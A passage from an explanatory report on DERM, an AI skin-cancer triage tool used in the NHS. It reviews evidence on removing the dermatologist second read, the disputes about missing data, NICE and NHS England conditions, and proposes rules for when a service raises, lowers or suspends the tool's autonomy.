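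These possibilities need different remedies. The designers might have the system warn the controller when conditions approach the limits of its intended use. The airport might train her differently and watch for unusual patterns in what she accepts. Larwood and colleagues don't test whether their method finds more failures than other methods do. A hospital could still use the method to choose which situations to simulate and which errors to plant.

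### From second reader to autonomous discharge

DERM (Deep Ensemble for Recognition of Malignancy), made by the London company Skin Analytics, shows how a service can move towards autonomy and how hard it is to decide whether the evidence is sufficient. When a family doctor in the UK refers a patient urgently for suspected skin cancer, staff photograph each lesion through a magnifying lens called a dermoscope. If DERM labels every lesion benign, the patient can leave the urgent pathway. Otherwise a dermatologist reviews the case.

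*Real-world post-deployment performance of a novel machine learning-based digital health technology* (Thomas, Hyde and colleagues, 2023) covers two NHS hospitals from July 2021 to October 2022. A dermatologist working with the company checked every patient DERM had marked for discharge. The company updated the software in April 2022. Where the table gives two percentages, they are for Birmingham and West Suffolk.

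| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients DERM marked for discharge | 1,561 | 1,783 |
| Discharges the second reader overturned | 583 (37%) | 734 (41%) |
| Cancers recorded among those overturned | 12 | 0 |
| Sensitivity for cancer | 96.0%, 99.3% | 98.9%, 100% |
| Sensitivity for all lesions needing referral | 93.4%, 94.9% | 87.4%, 89.5% |
| Specificity for benign lesions | 49.4%, 40.7% | 73.4%, 70.1% |

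Thomas and colleagues, some of whom worked for the company, concluded that the results supported removing the second read. They suggested that a service keep the second read until the software has met its sensitivity targets for at least six months at two or more sites. DERM's targets were 95% for melanoma and squamous cell carcinoma (a cancer that can spread), and 90% for basal cell carcinoma (which rarely does) and two kinds of precancer.

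Anderson, Lo and Guitera (2024), in a commentary under the same title, disagreed. DERM had not assessed about a quarter of the 14,500 patients, and the paper didn't break down the reasons. After the software update, the share of patients with a recorded cancer also fell from 15.9% to 8.0% in Birmingham and from 15.5% to 9.7% in West Suffolk. An update can't change how many patients have cancer, and Anderson and colleagues suspect that many were still waiting for a biopsy or its result.

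In its *Response*, the DERM team accepts that this criticism is partly correct but denies that it substantially undermines the findings. It adds that DERM also met the targets in later monitoring of about 30,000 lesions at 11 NHS deployments.

If the earlier cancer rates had continued, the hospitals would have recorded about 460 more cancers in the second period. In the first period, the second reader caught 12 of the 1,315 recorded cancers (0.9%) after DERM had marked the patients for discharge. At the same rate, the missing results would include roughly four such cancers. This estimate could be too low, because version B marked a larger share of patients for discharge.

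An independent study has since found such cases. In *Real-world diagnostic performance of artificial intelligence in skin cancer screening*, Earnshaw, Cheung and colleagues (2026) examined the first 1,230 lesions that DERM assessed at a hospital trust in north-west England, where a person still reviewed every planned discharge. Among 311 lesions that DERM had labelled and a dermatologist then reviewed remotely, four that DERM had called benign were cancers (three basal cell carcinomas and one squamous cell carcinoma). Earnshaw and colleagues conclude that removing human review may be premature.

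If DERM had marked all 311 for discharge, the rate of missed cancers was 1.3%. Four cases are too few for a precise estimate, and the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.4% to 3.3%. According to *NHS South East rolls out skin cancer AI that discharges patients alone* (Stanciuc, 2026), Skin Analytics' monitoring data indicate that DERM rules out cancer correctly 99.5% of the time. If this means that 99.5% of the patients it calls benign have no cancer, the company's rate of missed cancers is 0.5%, which is within that range.

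### The conditions on DERM's use

In *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* (2025), NICE, which evaluates treatments and technologies for the NHS, recommended the AI system DERM for three years while the company behind it gathers more evidence. The company must confirm every year that it is gathering this evidence, or NICE can revise or withdraw the recommendation. Services should monitor DERM's accuracy, and a professional should review results for people with black or brown skin, for whom there is much less data.

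NHS England's *AI based skin lesion analysis technology* says that patients should give informed consent. It also says that new sites should consider starting with a second read, and can move to autonomous use "once there is local confidence in implementation practices", but it sets no numerical threshold for that confidence. Skin Analytics' *Deploying DERM in NHS Secondary Care* interprets the second-read stage as a time for staff to learn to take good photographs and exclude unsuitable lesions, because it considers DERM's own performance not to be in question.

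A hospital could set a firmer condition. According to NICE, about 6% of urgent skin referrals turn out to be cancer, so around 1,000 assessed patients would include 59 cancers. A local test would therefore be much quicker there than in a service where only 1% of cases are genuine.

Skin Analytics estimates that dropping the second read would save a hospital trust with 10,000 urgent referrals about £60,000 and 900 dermatologist appointments. NICE cites an estimate that keeping it could raise sensitivity from 95% to about 98%. With a quarter of referrals unsuitable for DERM, the trust would find about 14 more cancers. The 900 appointments might also help find cancers, since Thomas and colleagues report that about a quarter of melanomas are found in routine referrals or follow-up. But NICE's committee was unsure how much time DERM would free, because many patients may move to the non-urgent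 list.

The British Association of Dermatologists wanted a dermatologist to have some input for every patient until there was more evidence, according to The Independent's *New AI tool to spot skin cancer to be used in NHS*. Even so, Skin Analytics (2026) announced in October that DERM would go live in all 18 NHS trusts in the South East of England, in a three-year programme covering another nine million people.

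The latest results, presented that autumn, cover 8,391 patients on an autonomous pathway at two hospital sites. HealthDay's *EADV* (2026) reports that 86% of patients consented to an autonomous decision. After exclusions, the AI system discharged 31% of patients at one site and 25% at the other. Missed cancers were rare, and the researchers identified no harm within the available follow-up. The value of the finding of no harm depends on the length of the follow-up, since a discharged patient with a slow-growing cancer may not return for many months.

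### Rules for changing the level of autonomy

A service should fix its own rules before it sees the results. These would suit the invented service with 10,000 cases a month, and the numbers are illustrative:

| Change | What triggers it | What staff do |
|---|---|---|
| Raise autonomy | At least six months of results, with no more than four misses in the first 181 true cases followed up | Let the AI system clear the lowest-scored cases alone, except in patient groups with too little data |
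| Lower autonomy | The share cleared moves by two percentage points without explanation, or two missed cancers have the same cause | Read all cleared cases again until they find the cause |
| Suspend use | Results go to the wrong patients, an unapproved version is running, or a fault could affect many cases | Switch to the manual procedure and recheck recent cases |
| Restart after an update | Any change to the model, cut-off, camera or display | Keep reading every case while they compare the old and new versions |

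As at the invented insurer, any reader may suspend the system, but only a named manager may restart it. Similarly, any reader should be able to lower the level, but only a named manager should be able to raise it. Lowering it unnecessarily wastes some of the service's reading time, whereas if it is raised too early, patients with cancer may go home without treatment.

Good results at other sites do not justify raising the level. In modelling by NIHR ARC KSS, a publicly funded research group, DERM's estimated effects on costs and health varied between hospitals, with higher costs and worse health outcomes at two of them.

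After an update, the service can run the old and new versions on the same month's cases. If they disagree on 500 of 10,000, a senior reader needs to examine only those 500 to tell which version is better, because the two are equally accurate on the rest. The service then needs to test staff again as they work with the chosen version.

The service should compare several measures, because an update can improve one and worsen another. DERM's 2022 update improved sensitivity for cancer in Birmingham and raised specificity from 49.4% to 73.4%, but sensitivity for all lesions needing referral fell from 93.4% to 87.4%.

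New equipment needs the same caution. Skin Analytics (2026) announced in June that a new product, DERM Zero, could assess skin lesions autonomously from ordinary smartphone photographs, without a dermoscope. In an earlier study of DERM, *Effectiveness of an image analyzing AI-based Digital Health Technology*, the system's outputs agreed only moderately across photographs from different cameras. A clinic that changes its camera should therefore restore the second read until it has tested the new images, even if the software is the same.
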